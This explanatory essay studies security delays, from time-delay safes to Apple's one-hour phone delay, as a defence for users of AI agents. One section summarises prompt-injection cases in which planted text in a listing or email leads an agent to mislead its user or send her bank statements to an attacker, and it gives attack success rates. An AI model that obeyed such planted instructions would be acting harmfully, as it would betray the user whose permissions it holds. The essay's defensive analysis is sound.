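# Security delays against account takeover as a model for hijacked AI agents

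## What a security delay is and what it needs in order to work

A security delay is a compulsory wait between the request for a sensitive action and the moment the action takes effect. It gives the real owner of an account time to notice an attacker and stop him. Suppose a thief gets into a woman's email account at two in the afternoon and requests a password change, and at three she reads an automatic message about it. If the change took effect immediately, she has already lost the account, and the thief has had an hour to use it to reset her passwords elsewhere. If the provider delays every password change by a day, she can still cancel the request.

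Banks, email providers, mobile carriers and cryptocurrency exchanges use security delays, and shops fit them to safes. Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* describes a one-hour delay for actions such as changing the account password when the phone is away from familiar places. A security delay on a single transfer or withdrawal is called a hold.

These delays mainly address account takeover, in which an attacker gains control of someone's account and acts as its owner. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) reports more than 5,100 complaints between January and November 2025, with losses above $262 million. In a typical case, the criminal poses as bank staff and persuades the owner to reveal a password and a one-time code. The criminal then logs in to the real site, resets the password to lock the owner out, and quickly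 wires the money to accounts often linked to cryptocurrency wallets. The owner can ask the bank to recall the payment, but the money has usually left those accounts by then.

A login check would not have helped, because the thief passed it with the owner's own code. A security delay is designed for cases like this, where the wrong person may already be logged in.

People easily confuse a confirmation prompt with a delay. With a prompt, the action goes ahead as soon as whoever is at the controls approves it, so a thief at the controls can approve it. If nobody responds, a prompt blocks the action, whereas a delay lets it through once the time is up. *Right to History*, a 2026 design for supervising AI programs, uses the word "hold" for a kind of prompt. A held action waits for a person to answer, and the system refuses it if the time runs out. This is safer when the owner is away, but someone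 has to answer for every legitimate action, whereas the owner has to respond to a delay only when something is wrong.

A refund comes after the loss. Britain requires banks to repay many victims of one class of fraud, and *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade body UK Finance, says that 88 per cent of eligible losses were repaid in the first year. The report also argues that repayment does not stop the fraud, because the criminals keep the money. With most cryptocurrencies, nobody can reverse the payment, and a refund cannot restore the privacy of a message that a thief has read.

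### The basic condition

Let D be the length of the delay. Let N be the time from the request until the owner notices it, and R the further time until the owner has actually stopped it. The delay prevents the loss only if

N + R < D.

The idea is older than online accounts. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on physical security, explains that after an intruder sets off a sensor, walls and locks must delay him long enough for guards to assess the alarm and arrive. Winn Schwartau applied the idea to computer networks as time-based security, which he set out in *Time-based security explained* (1998). His rule is P > D + R, where P is how long the protection holds, D is the time to detect the attack (not the delay), and R is the time to respond. In an article for Cyber Defense Magazine, he applies the rule to a jewellery shop. A hammer breaks the window instantly, so P is zero. If the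 alarm takes one second and the police take two minutes, the robbers have 121 seconds to fill their bags.

Once a thief has logged in with a valid password, almost nothing slows him down. A security delay makes him wait for a period fixed by rule. Because the length of the wait does not depend on how hard a barrier is to break, a skilled thief waits as long as a clumsy one, provided he cannot bypass the delay.

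Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief requests a transfer from a woman's account and the bank immediately sends an alert to her phone. Cancelling the transfer takes her 15 minutes on the bank's telephone line. If the request comes in the afternoon and she sees the alert after 20 minutes, N + R is 35 minutes and a one-hour hold is enough. If it comes at one in the morning and she sleeps until seven, a one-hour hold releases the money at two, five hours before she wakes. An eight-hour hold lasts until nine, so she can cancel in time if the telephone line is open when she wakes. If the line doesn't open until nine, she finishes the call at a quarter past nine, 15 minutes after the money has left.

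| Invented case | N | R | N + R | 1-hour hold | 8-hour hold | 24-hour hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, phone nearby | 20 min | 15 min | 35 min | stops it | stops it | stops it |
| Asleep | 6 h | 15 min | 6 h 15 min | too short | stops it | stops it |
| Asleep, line opens at nine | 6 h | 2 h 15 min | 8 h 15 min | too short | too short | stops it |
| Camping without a signal | 48 h | 15 min | 48 h 15 min | too short | too short | too short |

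If attacks came at random hours, a delay could stop a share of them equal to the probability that N + R is less than D. But a thief who knows the length of the hold can strike at night or on a holiday, so the owner's slow hours matter more than her average ones. A longer D covers more of those hours, but it also makes every honest customer wait longer to make a transfer.

Noticing an attack quickly is not enough if the response is slow. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017), a mathematical treatment of Schwartau's idea, opens with the example of an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked his own flight in February 2014. He told ground control what he was doing, so N was close to zero. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 on a Monday morning without a Swiss military escort, because the Swiss Air Force did not operate before eight on weekdays.

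The same authors studied how long organisations took to discover hacking and malicious software. Among 150 publicly reported incidents with an exact discovery time, the average was about 198 days, and defenders found fewer than a quarter of the attacks within 20 days. The sample is small and made up of organisations, many of them large, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a bank customer reads a text message. It does suggest how large N can be when the attacker works quietly and nothing alerts the victim, and no bank could make its customers wait that long for a payment.

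### Four requirements

The inequality assumes four conditions that every security delay depends on: the trigger fires, the warning reaches the owner, there is a way to cancel that the attacker cannot block, and the harm has not already happened.

The trigger is the event or condition that starts the delay. If it does not fire, D is zero and the owner's speed does not matter. According to the military handbook, barriers should cover every path an intruder could take, and accounts need the same coverage. For example, if a provider delays password changes but lets anyone change the recovery phone number at once, a thief can change the number first and use it to reset the password.

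Without a warning, N has no upper limit unless the owner checks regularly. A cryptocurrency vault, for example, is a program that holds the owner's coins and releases them only after a waiting period, say 24 hours, during which the owner can cancel the withdrawal. *Phoenix* (Kirstein, Grossman and colleagues, 2021) explains that the earliest design is safe as long as the owner looks at the vault once in every delay period. In fact, she has to look slightly more often. If she checks every T hours, a thief who strikes just after a check goes unnoticed for T hours, so the condition becomes T + R < D.

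Few people will keep that up for years, so some vaults rely on a watchtower, a program that watches for withdrawals and alerts the owner. A thief can then attack the watchtower. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) describes a thief who has the spending keys and the prepared withdrawal transactions, and who also silences the watchtower. He starts the withdrawal and waits out the delay, and the owner can lose everything.

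Cancelling raises a similar problem, because R is unlimited if the owner notices in time but cannot stop the action. In the earliest vaults, the same key could withdraw and cancel, so a thief who stole it had the same powers as the owner. A later design used a separate key for cancelling. In Kirstein and colleagues' design, that key is kept somewhere hard to reach, such as a bank safe, and can also revoke a stolen withdrawal key. Without that power, the owner would have to keep cancelling the thief's requests forever. Keeping the key in a safe makes R longer, since somebody has to travel there. Both the warning and the cancellation need an independent channel, one that the attacker can neither read nor control.

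The last requirement is that the harm must not have happened yet when the delay starts. A delay works well for a bank transfer because the money leaves at a definite moment that the bank controls. It doesn't work well against copying, which can happen before the delay starts. If a thief spends ten minutes reading a mailbox before he asks to change its password, a delay on the change may save the account, but he has already read the mail.

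### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that acts for a user through tools such as email, a browser or a payment account. A language model is software that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An agent with access to a user's mailbox can send a reply that an ordinary chatbot could only suggest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* says the term "AI agent" has no settled definition, but the industry group's working description is similar to the one given here.

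Agents read a lot of content that their users did not write. This exposes them to prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in that content as if they came from its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a mild example. A user asks an agent to research apartments that meet her preferences, and one landlord has added an instruction to his listing for any AI reading it to choose that apartment regardless of those preferences. If the agent complies, she gets a poor recommendation and may waste an afternoon on a viewing. In OpenAI's more serious example, an agent is answering overnight emails, and an attacker uses one of them to trick it into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to him.

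The weakness arises because developers' instructions and outside material reach the model as a single input. Attackers exploit this lack of separation, according to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that the problem can be completely cured. A database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it holds its user's powers and an outsider can get it to misuse them.

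How often the attack works depends heavily on the model and the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3 per cent succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 per cent against the most resistant model to 8.5 per cent against the least. The best models have since improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted the attacks in all 129 browser scenarios, although attackers who had 15 attempts in a more general test still succeeded 2 per cent of the time. Other agents are much more vulnerable. *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, found that an average of 19.6 per cent of attacks succeeded across models without added defences.

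Even a low success rate is a concern, because an attacker can plant the same text on many pages and wait. In late 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen significant numbers of attackers use the technique. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that by August 2026 criminals were developing tools for it.

A hijacked agent serves an attacker's aims while holding its user's permissions. It acts within a legitimate session, meaning a logged-in connection that the user opened or allowed. Its requests to the bank or email provider carry the user's valid credentials, because the user gave the agent access.

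### Where a hijacked agent fits

Fraud statistics sort cases by who made the payment. In unauthorised fraud, which includes account takeover, a third party makes the payment without the account holder's consent. In an authorised scam, the fraudster tricks the account holder into making it, for instance to a fake investment firm. UK Finance records £703.4 million of unauthorised losses in 2025, mostly from misuse of cards, and £576.4 million of authorised losses. There were far fewer authorised cases, but they averaged roughly £2,300 each, compared with about £180 for unauthorised ones.

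The distinction matters because a delay relies on the owner to object. The victim of a takeover objects as soon as she learns of it. The victim of an investment scam made the payment herself, so a message about it tells her nothing new. UK Finance observes that people who believe in such an investment tend to pay regardless of warnings, and that some take years to realise they were scammed. N then lasts until the victim stops believing in the investment. A hold of a day or two may still help if she uses the time to talk to a relative or bank staff, but the hold has to change her mind, which is harder than informing her.

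A hijacked agent resembles both an authorised scam and an account takeover. The attacker deceives the agent, as a scammer deceives a customer, and the agent makes the payment with genuine credentials. But the owner has not been deceived and does not want the payment, so she has every reason to cancel if a warning reaches her, as in a takeover. A security delay therefore looks like a natural remedy.

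Timing strengthens the comparison. The thief in the FBI's cases wires the money out quickly because his chances shrink once the owner looks at the account. Someone who hijacks an agent also benefits from finishing early, since people use agents so that they don't have to look. In OpenAI's example, the user hands over her inbox because she is busy that morning. If the agent can send a payment within a minute and she reviews its work at lunch, N is several hours, and a hold until the evening would give her time to stop the payment. However, a thief often logs in from an unfamiliar device, which can trigger a hold, whereas the agent works in a session the user opened herself. The agent may also be reading the inbox where the bank sends its warning.

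## Time-delay safes and what robbery research shows

Shops used security delays long before most people had an online account, and researchers can use police counts of robberies to check whether the delays helped. The usual device is a time-delay safe, which has an electronic timer in its lock. When a pharmacist who needs morphine enters the correct combination, the timer starts, and the door stays locked until the set time has passed.

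In Ontario, Canada, every community pharmacy must keep its narcotics in a time-delay safe. The delay must last at least five minutes, and the regulator forbids override codes, keys and any other way to bypass it, according to the Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Time-Delayed Safes*. The pharmacy must also post a sign at each public entrance and another in or beside the dispensary. In North Carolina, the American chain CVS uses bright red signs that mention the safes, surveillance and alarms, according to ABC11's *CVS adds time-delay safes in NC stores to prevent opioid robberies*.

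### Why a short wait deters robbers

In CTV News' *Seeing a tripling of opioid robberies, this pharmacy is equipping stores*, a manager at the Rexall pharmacy chain estimated that a robbery takes two to five minutes. If the robber has to wait another five minutes for the safe, he spends at least twice as long in the shop, and an employee may press an alarm or a customer may walk in during that time. The clerk cannot speed up the timer even if he threatens her. David Green, a detective in Edmonton, told the Alberta College of Pharmacy, the provincial regulator, that a robber who knows he will have to wait probably won't try.

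The delay also reduces what a robber can take at once, because if he leaves before the safe opens, he gets only what was outside it. Clarke and McGrath (1990), in *Cash Reduction and Robbery Prevention in Australian Betting Shops*, cite interviews in which most convenience-store robbers said they would not risk a robbery for less than US$100.

A safe can therefore deter robbers even when it fails the basic condition, N + R < D. In a shop, N is close to zero because the robber is standing in front of the staff, and R is the time the police take to arrive. If they take eight minutes, a robber who waits out a five-minute delay escapes with the drugs. But he doesn't know in advance how long they will take, so he may decide at the door not to risk it.

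### Betting shops in Victoria

Clarke and McGrath studied betting shops in the Australian state of Victoria, where a public agency ran about 430 outlets. In late 1980 the agency gave its sellers cash boxes with time locks. In late 1981 it limited the cash in each drawer to A$500, and in late 1987 it put time locks on the main safes. Notices at the entrances advertised the measures.

Armed robberies of the shops fell from 47 in 1980 to 20 in 1981 and 11 in 1983. Over the same three years, robberies of banks in Victoria rose from 44 to 104, and those of commercial premises in general rose from 343 to 400. This comparison makes the study stronger than a plain before-and-after count. The cash limit began only in late 1981, so it can explain little of that year's fall. The time-lock boxes and the notices about them are the more likely cause.

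The later evidence is less clear. Robberies of the shops rose back to 28 in 1987, then halved in 1988 after the agency put time locks on the main safes. But robberies of commercial premises in general also fell by 40 per cent in 1988, so the new locks may explain little of the drop. The average haul was lower in most years after 1979, but it almost returned to its old level in 1984 and exceeded it in 1987.

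The cash boxes cost A$360,000 for about 400 shops. Clarke and McGrath estimated that by the end of 1986 the boxes had saved just over A$250,000 more than they cost. The researchers call this estimate crude because they assumed that robberies of the shops would otherwise have followed the trend elsewhere.

A 1988 Florida study by Hunter, however, found that robbers were just as likely to hit convenience stores whose signs advertised limited cash and a drop safe or time-release safe as those without such signs. The signs may do little by themselves, or the stores most at risk may have been the ones that put them up, which would hide some of the benefit.

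### Pharmacies and the opioid robberies

In the 2000s and 2010s, robbers in North America increasingly targeted pharmacies for opioid painkillers, which they could sell. Walgreens installed its first time-delay safes in Washington State in 2009, as Drug Topics reported. CVS began installing them in Indianapolis in 2015, and CVS Health (2023) announced that it had installed them in more than 9,000 stores. British Columbia began requiring the safes in September 2015 and Alberta in July 2022. Ontario's regulator approved its own requirement in March 2023.

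The CVS figures come from the company itself and appear in CBS News' *CVS Installs Time-Delay Safes At All Illinois Pharmacy Locations*. The Ontario Pharmacists Association's *Time delay Safes in Community Pharmacies* (2023) gives a figure for Walgreens. The Canadian counts come from police and regulators and appear in the College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's *DRUGSAFEBC UPDATE* (2016), the Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Safer pharmacies, safer communities* (2023) and Global News (2024).

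| Place | Figure from | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 Walgreens stores | Ontario Pharmacists Association | no count given | 76% lower robbery rate |
| 158 CVS stores around Indianapolis | CVS, through CBS News | no count given | 70% fewer within a year |
| British Columbia | College of Pharmacists of British Columbia | 41 from January to mid-September 2015 | 8 in the next ten months |
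| Calgary | Alberta College of Pharmacy | 89 in 2021 | 58 in 2022, 3 by late September 2023 |
| Toronto | police, through Global News | 60 by April 2023 | 10 by April 2024 |

None of these figures has a comparison group, and in Indianapolis other things changed at the same time. Police attributed the fall in robberies to the arrest of 40 people they held responsible for more than 100 of them, according to The Indy Channel's *Fewer pharmacy robberies in Indy but problem has moved to soft targets* (2016). CVS and Walgreens had also begun hiring off-duty officers as guards. Pharmacy robberies across the city fell 87 per cent, from about 31 a month in early 2015 to 4 a month at the end of the year, a larger drop than CVS reports for its own stores. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that stores with the safes did better than the rest. Walgreens had already installed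 safes in Indiana in 2014, according to the Partnership to End Addiction's *Indiana Leads Country in Pharmacy Robberies*, and it was still one of the two chains that robbers targeted in early 2015.

The most careful study of pharmacies comes from British Columbia. In *An evaluation of bylaw and policy changes on pharmacy robberies*, Andresen, Mann and colleagues (2019) used monthly police counts up to April 2017 to test whether robberies changed suddenly when the rule began, allowing for seasons and longer trends. They estimated that robberies in Vancouver fell by 83 per cent with all their control variables included and by 94 per cent in a simpler model. In the area around the city, robberies declined by about 20 per cent a month after the rule, but only in the simpler model. The estimate for the province's interior was similar but statistically weaker. They found no effect on Vancouver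 Island, perhaps because it had few pharmacy robberies to begin with. Alberta's regulator later cited the 94 per cent as if it applied to all of British Columbia.

Overall robberies in Vancouver had been declining for years while pharmacy robberies rose, so a general fall in crime is a poor explanation for the sudden drop in pharmacy robberies. Andresen and colleagues say overall robberies are not a true control group and that their design cannot establish the cause. The rule also required cameras, motion sensors and signs, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the timer. The regulator that wrote the rule paid for the study and employed one of its five authors, although the paper says the regulator played no part in the design or analysis.

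Regulators also tend to act after a bad year, and robberies often fall after a bad year anyway. Toronto's pharmacy robberies rose from 49 in 2021 to 123 in 2022, before Ontario passed its rule. The Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Time-delayed safes are working* (2023) shows that Edmonton's last robbery of 2022 was in April, before Alberta's July deadline, though some pharmacies there already had the safes. Six more robberies followed in about five weeks in spring 2023, according to the college's *Pharmacy teams must remain vigilant to prevent robberies* (2023).

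Even so, the whole pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Three provinces introduced the safes in different years, and robberies then fell sharply in each. Time-delay safes probably reduce robberies when pharmacies combine them with signs and cameras, though nobody has measured how much the delay itself contributes.

### Whether robberies moved elsewhere

Criminologists use the term target hardening for measures that make a target more difficult to attack, such as locks, screens and guards. A common objection is displacement, in which crime shifts to other targets, methods, times or places. The Australian Institute of Criminology also counts a switch to a different type of crime as displacement. If every robber who avoided a pharmacy with a time-delay safe robbed the grocery store next door instead, the safe would protect the pharmacy without reducing the number of robberies in the town.

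*Target Hardening of Banks in Australia and Displacement of Robberies* (Clarke, Field and McGrath, 1991) examined whether robbers moved to other targets after Australian banks added screens, cameras, guards and time-delay locks. Firearm robberies of banks in Victoria fell from 110 in 1987 to 46 in 1988. Robberies of convenience stores and other shops also fell, from 152 to 94, as did those of petrol stations, pharmacies and motels, from 120 to 82. Regression analysis found no shift to other states and only a hint of a shift from banks to petrol stations, pharmacies and motels.

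This is less reassuring than it seems, because Clarke and colleagues doubted that bank security had caused the fall in robberies. The fall was too abrupt to be explained by a gradual upgrade, and police had recently arrested some very active robbers. If the arrests caused the fall, those robbers were no longer around to move to other targets. The study also did not check whether robbers had moved from well-protected banks to less protected ones.

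Other researchers did find that kind of shift. Grandjean (1990) compared 152 Swiss banks that had been robbed with 152 that had not, and found some displacement towards less protected banks but little towards other targets such as post offices. *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement* (Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, 2021) used the times and places of all Italian bank robberies over a decade and found that hiring a guard lowered a bank's chance of being robbed by 35 to 40 per cent, but that more than half of this reduction was offset by robberies at nearby banks without guards. These results concern guards and screens, so the share of robberies displaced by time-delay safes could be different.

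In Indianapolis, robbers turned to pharmacies inside grocery chains and large stores, which police attributed partly to new guards at CVS and Walgreens. Pharmacy robberies across the city still fell, so most did not move to another pharmacy. A province-wide rule leaves fewer poorly protected pharmacies to rob, which is partly why Ontario applies its rule even to pharmacies that stock no narcotics. Robbers could still turn to burglary, but Andresen and colleagues had no data on that.

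### Robbers who wait or hurt staff

Some robbers leave when they learn of the delay. Global News reported that two robbers in Richmond Hill, Ontario, fled after a pharmacist told them the safe would not open until the delay ended. In nearby Oakville, robbers held a gun to a manager's head and punched two employees. According to Global News, the delay made them leave without the drugs they had come for, but they took money and blood pressure medicine.

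In 2019, an assistant manager at a Texas phone shop explained the safe's time delay to an armed man, who apparently did not believe her. He grew agitated, made her empty the till and took her car, according to the Department of Justice's *Man Sentenced to 25+ Years in Prison for Robbing Cell Phone Store* (2022). Other robbers plan for the wait. The Dallas Observer's *How the Feds Took Down a Crew Robbing Phone Stores* describes a gang who tied up staff and customers and stayed for up to an hour until the safe opened, so the delay prolonged the victims' ordeal.

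The chains and regulators count robberies, but their figures do not show how often robbers wait or turn violent. CVS did not answer directly when CBS News asked about the danger. According to the Ontario Pharmacists Association, Edmonton police see no link between the safes and escalation. Grandjean found no increase in hostage taking at Swiss banks that had protected both tellers and staff entrances. That is mildly reassuring, but a protected teller is behind a barrier, whereas a clerk with a time-delay safe may have to stand next to the robber until it opens.

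### What carries over to online accounts

Shops announce the delay with a sign on the door. The delay can deter only thieves who know about it, though even a hidden one can interrupt a theft. The sign also supports the clerk's explanation that the safe won't open right away, which a robber might otherwise take for a trick. A bank or email provider that publishes its delay may also deter some thieves, although others can time their attacks around it.

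Nobody in the shop can waive the delay. If the clerk could open the safe early, the robber would have a reason to threaten her until she did. Similarly, if a logged-in user can switch off an account's delay at once, so can a thief with her password or a hijacked agent with her permissions. A criminal who meets her in person can also force her to switch it off, which is a particular danger for owners of cryptocurrency.

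A delay that nobody can waive also slows honest work, and people look for ways around it. Some Alberta pharmacists initially complained about the expense and the wait. In Ontario, investigators found safes left open, bypass codes in use and timers set to less than five minutes, according to the Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Practice Insight*. Some managers had falsely declared that they had a compliant safe. Calgary had three pharmacy robberies in the first nine months of 2023, and in all three, staff had left the safe open, so the delay D was zero.

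The comparison with safes is limited because waiting is riskier for a robber than for an account thief. A robber is exposed for as long as he stays in the shop, where witnesses can see him and the police may be on their way, so even five minutes can put him off. A thief who has logged in to an account from another country can request a transfer, close his laptop and come back when the delay ends. If the owner cancels the transfer, the thief may have lost only the attempt. An online delay therefore has to meet the basic condition, which a safe's delay does not, and may need to last hours or days.

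## The iPhone passcode thefts and Apple's one-hour delay

Apple gave the iPhone a one-hour security delay after thieves learned to take over people's accounts with a stolen phone and its passcode. Joanna Stern and Nicole Nguyen of the Wall Street Journal described these thefts in February 2023. Everyone they interviewed had lost a phone while out at night in bars and other public places, according to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Report About Thieves Spying on iPhone Passcodes* (2023). Typically, a thief watched the owner type the passcode and then took the phone. AppleInsider's *If both your iPhone and passcode get stolen, you're in deep trouble* reports that some victims said attackers had assaulted or threatened them, and that others believed they had been drugged.

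The thieves exploited a feature that let customers who had forgotten their Apple Account password reset it with the phone's passcode, as TRAILS, a university institute, explains in its summary *iPhone Passcodes Become an Opening to Steal One's Digital Life*. The Apple Account holds a customer's backups and photos and controls her other Apple devices. Because the reset didn't require the old password, a thief could set a new one and sign the owner's other devices out within seconds, according to AppleInsider's *Stolen Device Protection to thwart iPhone thieves with passcodes with time delay*. He could also turn off Find My, Apple's service for locating and locking a lost device, or set a recovery key that locked the owner out permanently.

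The passcode also opened the Keychain, where the iPhone stores passwords for banks and other services. One woman lost her Apple Account and about $10,000 from her bank. Some owners had added hardware security keys, small physical devices that confirm a login, but a thief with the passcode could remove those keys from the account.

The D in the basic condition was zero for the changes that left the owner unable to respond. Even if she noticed the theft within a minute, her password might no longer work and she might be unable to lock the phone from another device.

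Nobody knows how common the crime was. Alex Argiro, a former New York detective, told the Journal that it had increased over two years, and there were similar cases in Austin, Denver, Boston and London. Apple called the crime uncommon because a thief needs both the phone and the passcode.

### The Minneapolis ring

*Twelve Charged with Racketeering in Downtown Minneapolis Phone Theft Ring* (Hennepin County Attorney's Office, Minnesota, 2022) describes a group that had more than 40 victims between June 2021 and May 2022. Its members often picked drunk people at closing time. One member would chat to the victim and ask for the phone to add himself on social media. He made sure the victim unlocked it, then passed it to an accomplice, who sent money to the group through the payment services Venmo and Zelle or the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The group took other victims' phones by force.

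Aaron Johnson, a leading member, later explained his methods to Stern in a filmed prison interview. Gruber (2023), who writes about Apple, was struck by how little Johnson relied on spying. Johnson befriended people in bars and talked them into telling him their passcodes.

The scheme depended on speed. "It is kind of like a bank robbery, you got to be quick," Johnson said in the interview quoted in FOX 9's *Passcode Predators*. The mother of one victim told the station that within a few minutes she saw two transfers of $5,000 each from her son's savings account to his checking account, presumably so that the thieves could send the money on through a payment app. She noticed almost at once, but transfers that take minutes leave very little time to reach a bank.

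Johnson pleaded guilty to racketeering and was sentenced to 94 months, according to KARE 11. Star Tribune's *Participant in prolific Minneapolis smartphone theft ring sentenced to nearly eight years* (2023) reported that he was expected to spend about four and three-quarter years of that in prison. All twelve defendants eventually pleaded guilty, and seven went to prison.

Prosecutors put the losses at more than $300,000 over 33 incidents. *Key leader of cell phone robbery ring pleads guilty to racketeering* (Hennepin County Attorney's Office, 2023) includes in this total about $25,000 for the phones and $32,000 in cash that the thieves tried to take. The remainder is about $160,000 in stolen cash and $85,000 in stolen cryptocurrency, or roughly $7,400 per incident.

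Johnson's own figures are much higher. According to NDTV, he told the Journal that the group had stolen between $1 million and $2 million, and that on a good weekend he sold 30 iPhones and iPads for $20,000. No court tested these claims, and he may have exaggerated. But the official total is probably too low, since a prosecutor on the case believed many victims never came to light. Prosecutors said the group's buyer sent 1,135 phones worth more than $800,000 to Hong Kong. That is far more phones than the 33 incidents could have supplied, although the buyer may have bought phones from other thieves.

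### What Stolen Device Protection requires

Apple released its response, Stolen Device Protection, in January 2024, as AP News' *Why it's important to turn on Apple's new Stolen Device Protection* (2024) reported. It changes what a person can do with the passcode when the phone is away from familiar locations. Some actions now require a scan of the owner's face or fingerprint, with no option to enter the passcode instead. Others require a scan, an hour's wait and then a second scan. Apple gives these examples:

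| One scan, no passcode alternative | Scan, one-hour wait, second scan |
|---|---|
| Use passwords saved in the Keychain | Change the Apple Account password |
| Use payment cards saved in the Safari browser | Sign out of the Apple Account |
| Turn off Lost Mode, which locks a missing phone | Add or remove a trusted device, recovery key or recovery contact |
| Open an app that the owner has locked | Add or remove a face or fingerprint |
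| Erase the phone | Change the passcode |
| Apply for an Apple Card or see a virtual card number | Reset all settings |
| Transfer money from Apple Cash or Savings | Enrol the phone in a system that lets an organisation manage it remotely |
| Use the phone to set up a new device | Turn off Stolen Device Protection |
| Set up or transfer an eSIM, a digital SIM card | |

Most of the delayed actions would let a thief shut the owner out or weaken her protection. The delay on adding a face is especially important because a thief who registered his own face could pass every later scan. Before the feature existed, he needed only the passcode to do this.

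To keep a thief from avoiding the phone's delay by making the same changes elsewhere, Apple blocks them on its account website while the feature is on. Someone who tries to make them from a new device may also have to wait. Away from familiar locations, turning the feature off also requires two scans an hour apart, so a thief can't simply disable it first.

Familiar locations typically include the owner's home, her workplace and other places where she regularly uses the phone. There she can use the passcode without an extra scan or a delay. If she requests a change while she is out and then goes home, the phone may end the delay early. These exceptions spare owners most of the waiting, on the assumption that a thief is unlikely to have the phone at a familiar location.

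A thief might exploit that assumption by using the iPhone's record of significant locations to find a familiar spot and going there to avoid the checks, according to Mac Solutions Plus' *Use iOS 17.3's Stolen Device Protection to Reduce Harm*. An owner can prevent this by choosing "Always" in the settings, which applies the scans and the delay everywhere. USNH's *Security Delays with Stolen Device Protection*, a guide from the University System of New Hampshire's help desk, explains that the delay also applies everywhere if the phone has no location data because the owner has turned off location services. This is the safer way to fail, since missing location data makes the owner wait an hour but doesn't help a thief avoid the delay.

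A Samsung representative told a UK Parliament committee in June 2025 that the company had added a similar security delay to Google's identity check on its Galaxy S25 phones and was extending the delay to models from as far back as 2021.

### What the hour adds to a face scan

A thief who knows only the passcode fails the first face scan, so the one-hour delay never starts. The delay matters only if he can get past that scan once.

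The thief might trick or force the owner into looking at the phone while he holds it, or drug her and point it at her face. A setting called Attention Detection makes drugging her less effective by requiring her to look at the phone for Face ID to work, but if she is awake, she may still look when told to. If one scan were enough to change the password, the thief could take over the account with only a moment's access to her face.

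Two scans a minute apart would hardly help, since the thief could get both in the same encounter. With an hour between them, he has to stay with the victim or find her again. Most thieves want to be gone by then. Glenn Fleishman notes in *Stolen Device Protection may protect you from accessing your own device* that some who drugged their victims did remain nearby, though he thinks this is rare. A criminal prepared to hold someone for an hour can defeat the delay, like the phone-shop robbers who waited for the safe to open.

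When the hour is up, the iPhone does not make the change until someone scans the owner's face or finger a second time. D therefore has no fixed end if the thief fled with the phone after only one scan, which is why Apple (2025) says the owner "has longer than just the hour" to lock it.

Suppose a thief outside a bar gets a woman to look at her phone for the first face scan at one in the morning, starts a password change and runs off with the phone. She goes home drunk and wakes at nine, so N is eight hours. A plain one-hour delay would have let the change through at two. Under Apple's rule, the password is still unchanged at nine because the thief could not provide the second face scan.

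The same design could suit an AI agent if the owner herself had to give the second approval. A hijacked agent can easily wait an hour, so a delay that ends in automatic approval protects her only if she notices in time. The drawback of requiring her approval, as with a confirmation prompt, is that she has to approve every legitimate change.

The default setting requires neither scan at home. Fleishman writes that thieves drugged some of their victims at home rather than in bars. A thief who learns the passcode there can change the Apple Account password at once, unless the owner has chosen "Always". The setting also matters to an iPhone owner who lives with someone untrustworthy, since that person may know the owner's passcode and can use it at home.

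### Lost Mode

The delay is useful because it preserves the owner's ability to stop the thief with Lost Mode, which locks the phone remotely and suspends the payment cards on it. She can turn it on from any browser, such as the one on a friend's phone, by signing in at iCloud.com/find, selecting the stolen phone and marking it as lost.

Her account password is enough to sign in there. Apple normally also requires a code sent to a trusted device to log in to an Apple Account, but it drops the code for this purpose because that device may be the stolen phone. With Stolen Device Protection on, turning off Lost Mode requires a scan of her face or finger, so a thief with the passcode cannot undo the lock.

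The phone is sensibly easier to lock than to unlock, because wrongly unlocking it can do much more harm than wrongly locking it. If someone else learns the owner's password and marks her phone as lost, she can unlock it with her face. If a thief could unlock the phone as easily as she can lock it, Lost Mode would hardly slow him down.

An owner can use her account password to sign in and lock a stolen phone with Lost Mode. In the thefts that the Journal described, the thief changed the password first, so the owner could no longer sign in. While the change is delayed, her old password still works, and R can be a few minutes if she knows it. If she keeps it only in the stolen phone's Keychain, she will have to find another way to sign in, and R could become hours.

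A stolen phone is usually easier to notice than an online account takeover, because the phone is gone and the thief cannot hide that by deleting an email. N, the time the owner takes to notice, may be a minute or two for someone sober. The Minneapolis ring chose people who were likely to take longer.

A thief can also try to keep the command from reaching the phone. Simon Wingrove, a Google engineer, told the British MPs that his team had considered thieves who take a phone offline to defeat remote locking. The committee had also heard of thieves using foil and signal-blocking bags. To counter this, Google added a lock to Android phones that activates when a phone goes offline in a suspicious way. A thief can't use an offline phone to send money through apps such as Venmo or Zelle, but he can still read whatever is stored on it.

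The thief may also try to get the owner to undo the protection. Apple told the same committee that criminals send victims aggressive messages asking them to remove a stolen phone from their accounts. Apple used to suggest displaying a contact number on any phone in Lost Mode, so that an honest finder could call. Lovejoy (2026), in *What to do if your iPhone is stolen*, reports that Apple now advises against this when the owner knows the phone was stolen.

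### What a thief can still do

Stolen Device Protection does not apply its one-hour delay to payments. Apple Pay, which lets people pay in shops by holding the phone to a terminal, still accepts the passcode. In the invented case above, the thief could make purchases from one until nine, when the owner turned on Lost Mode.

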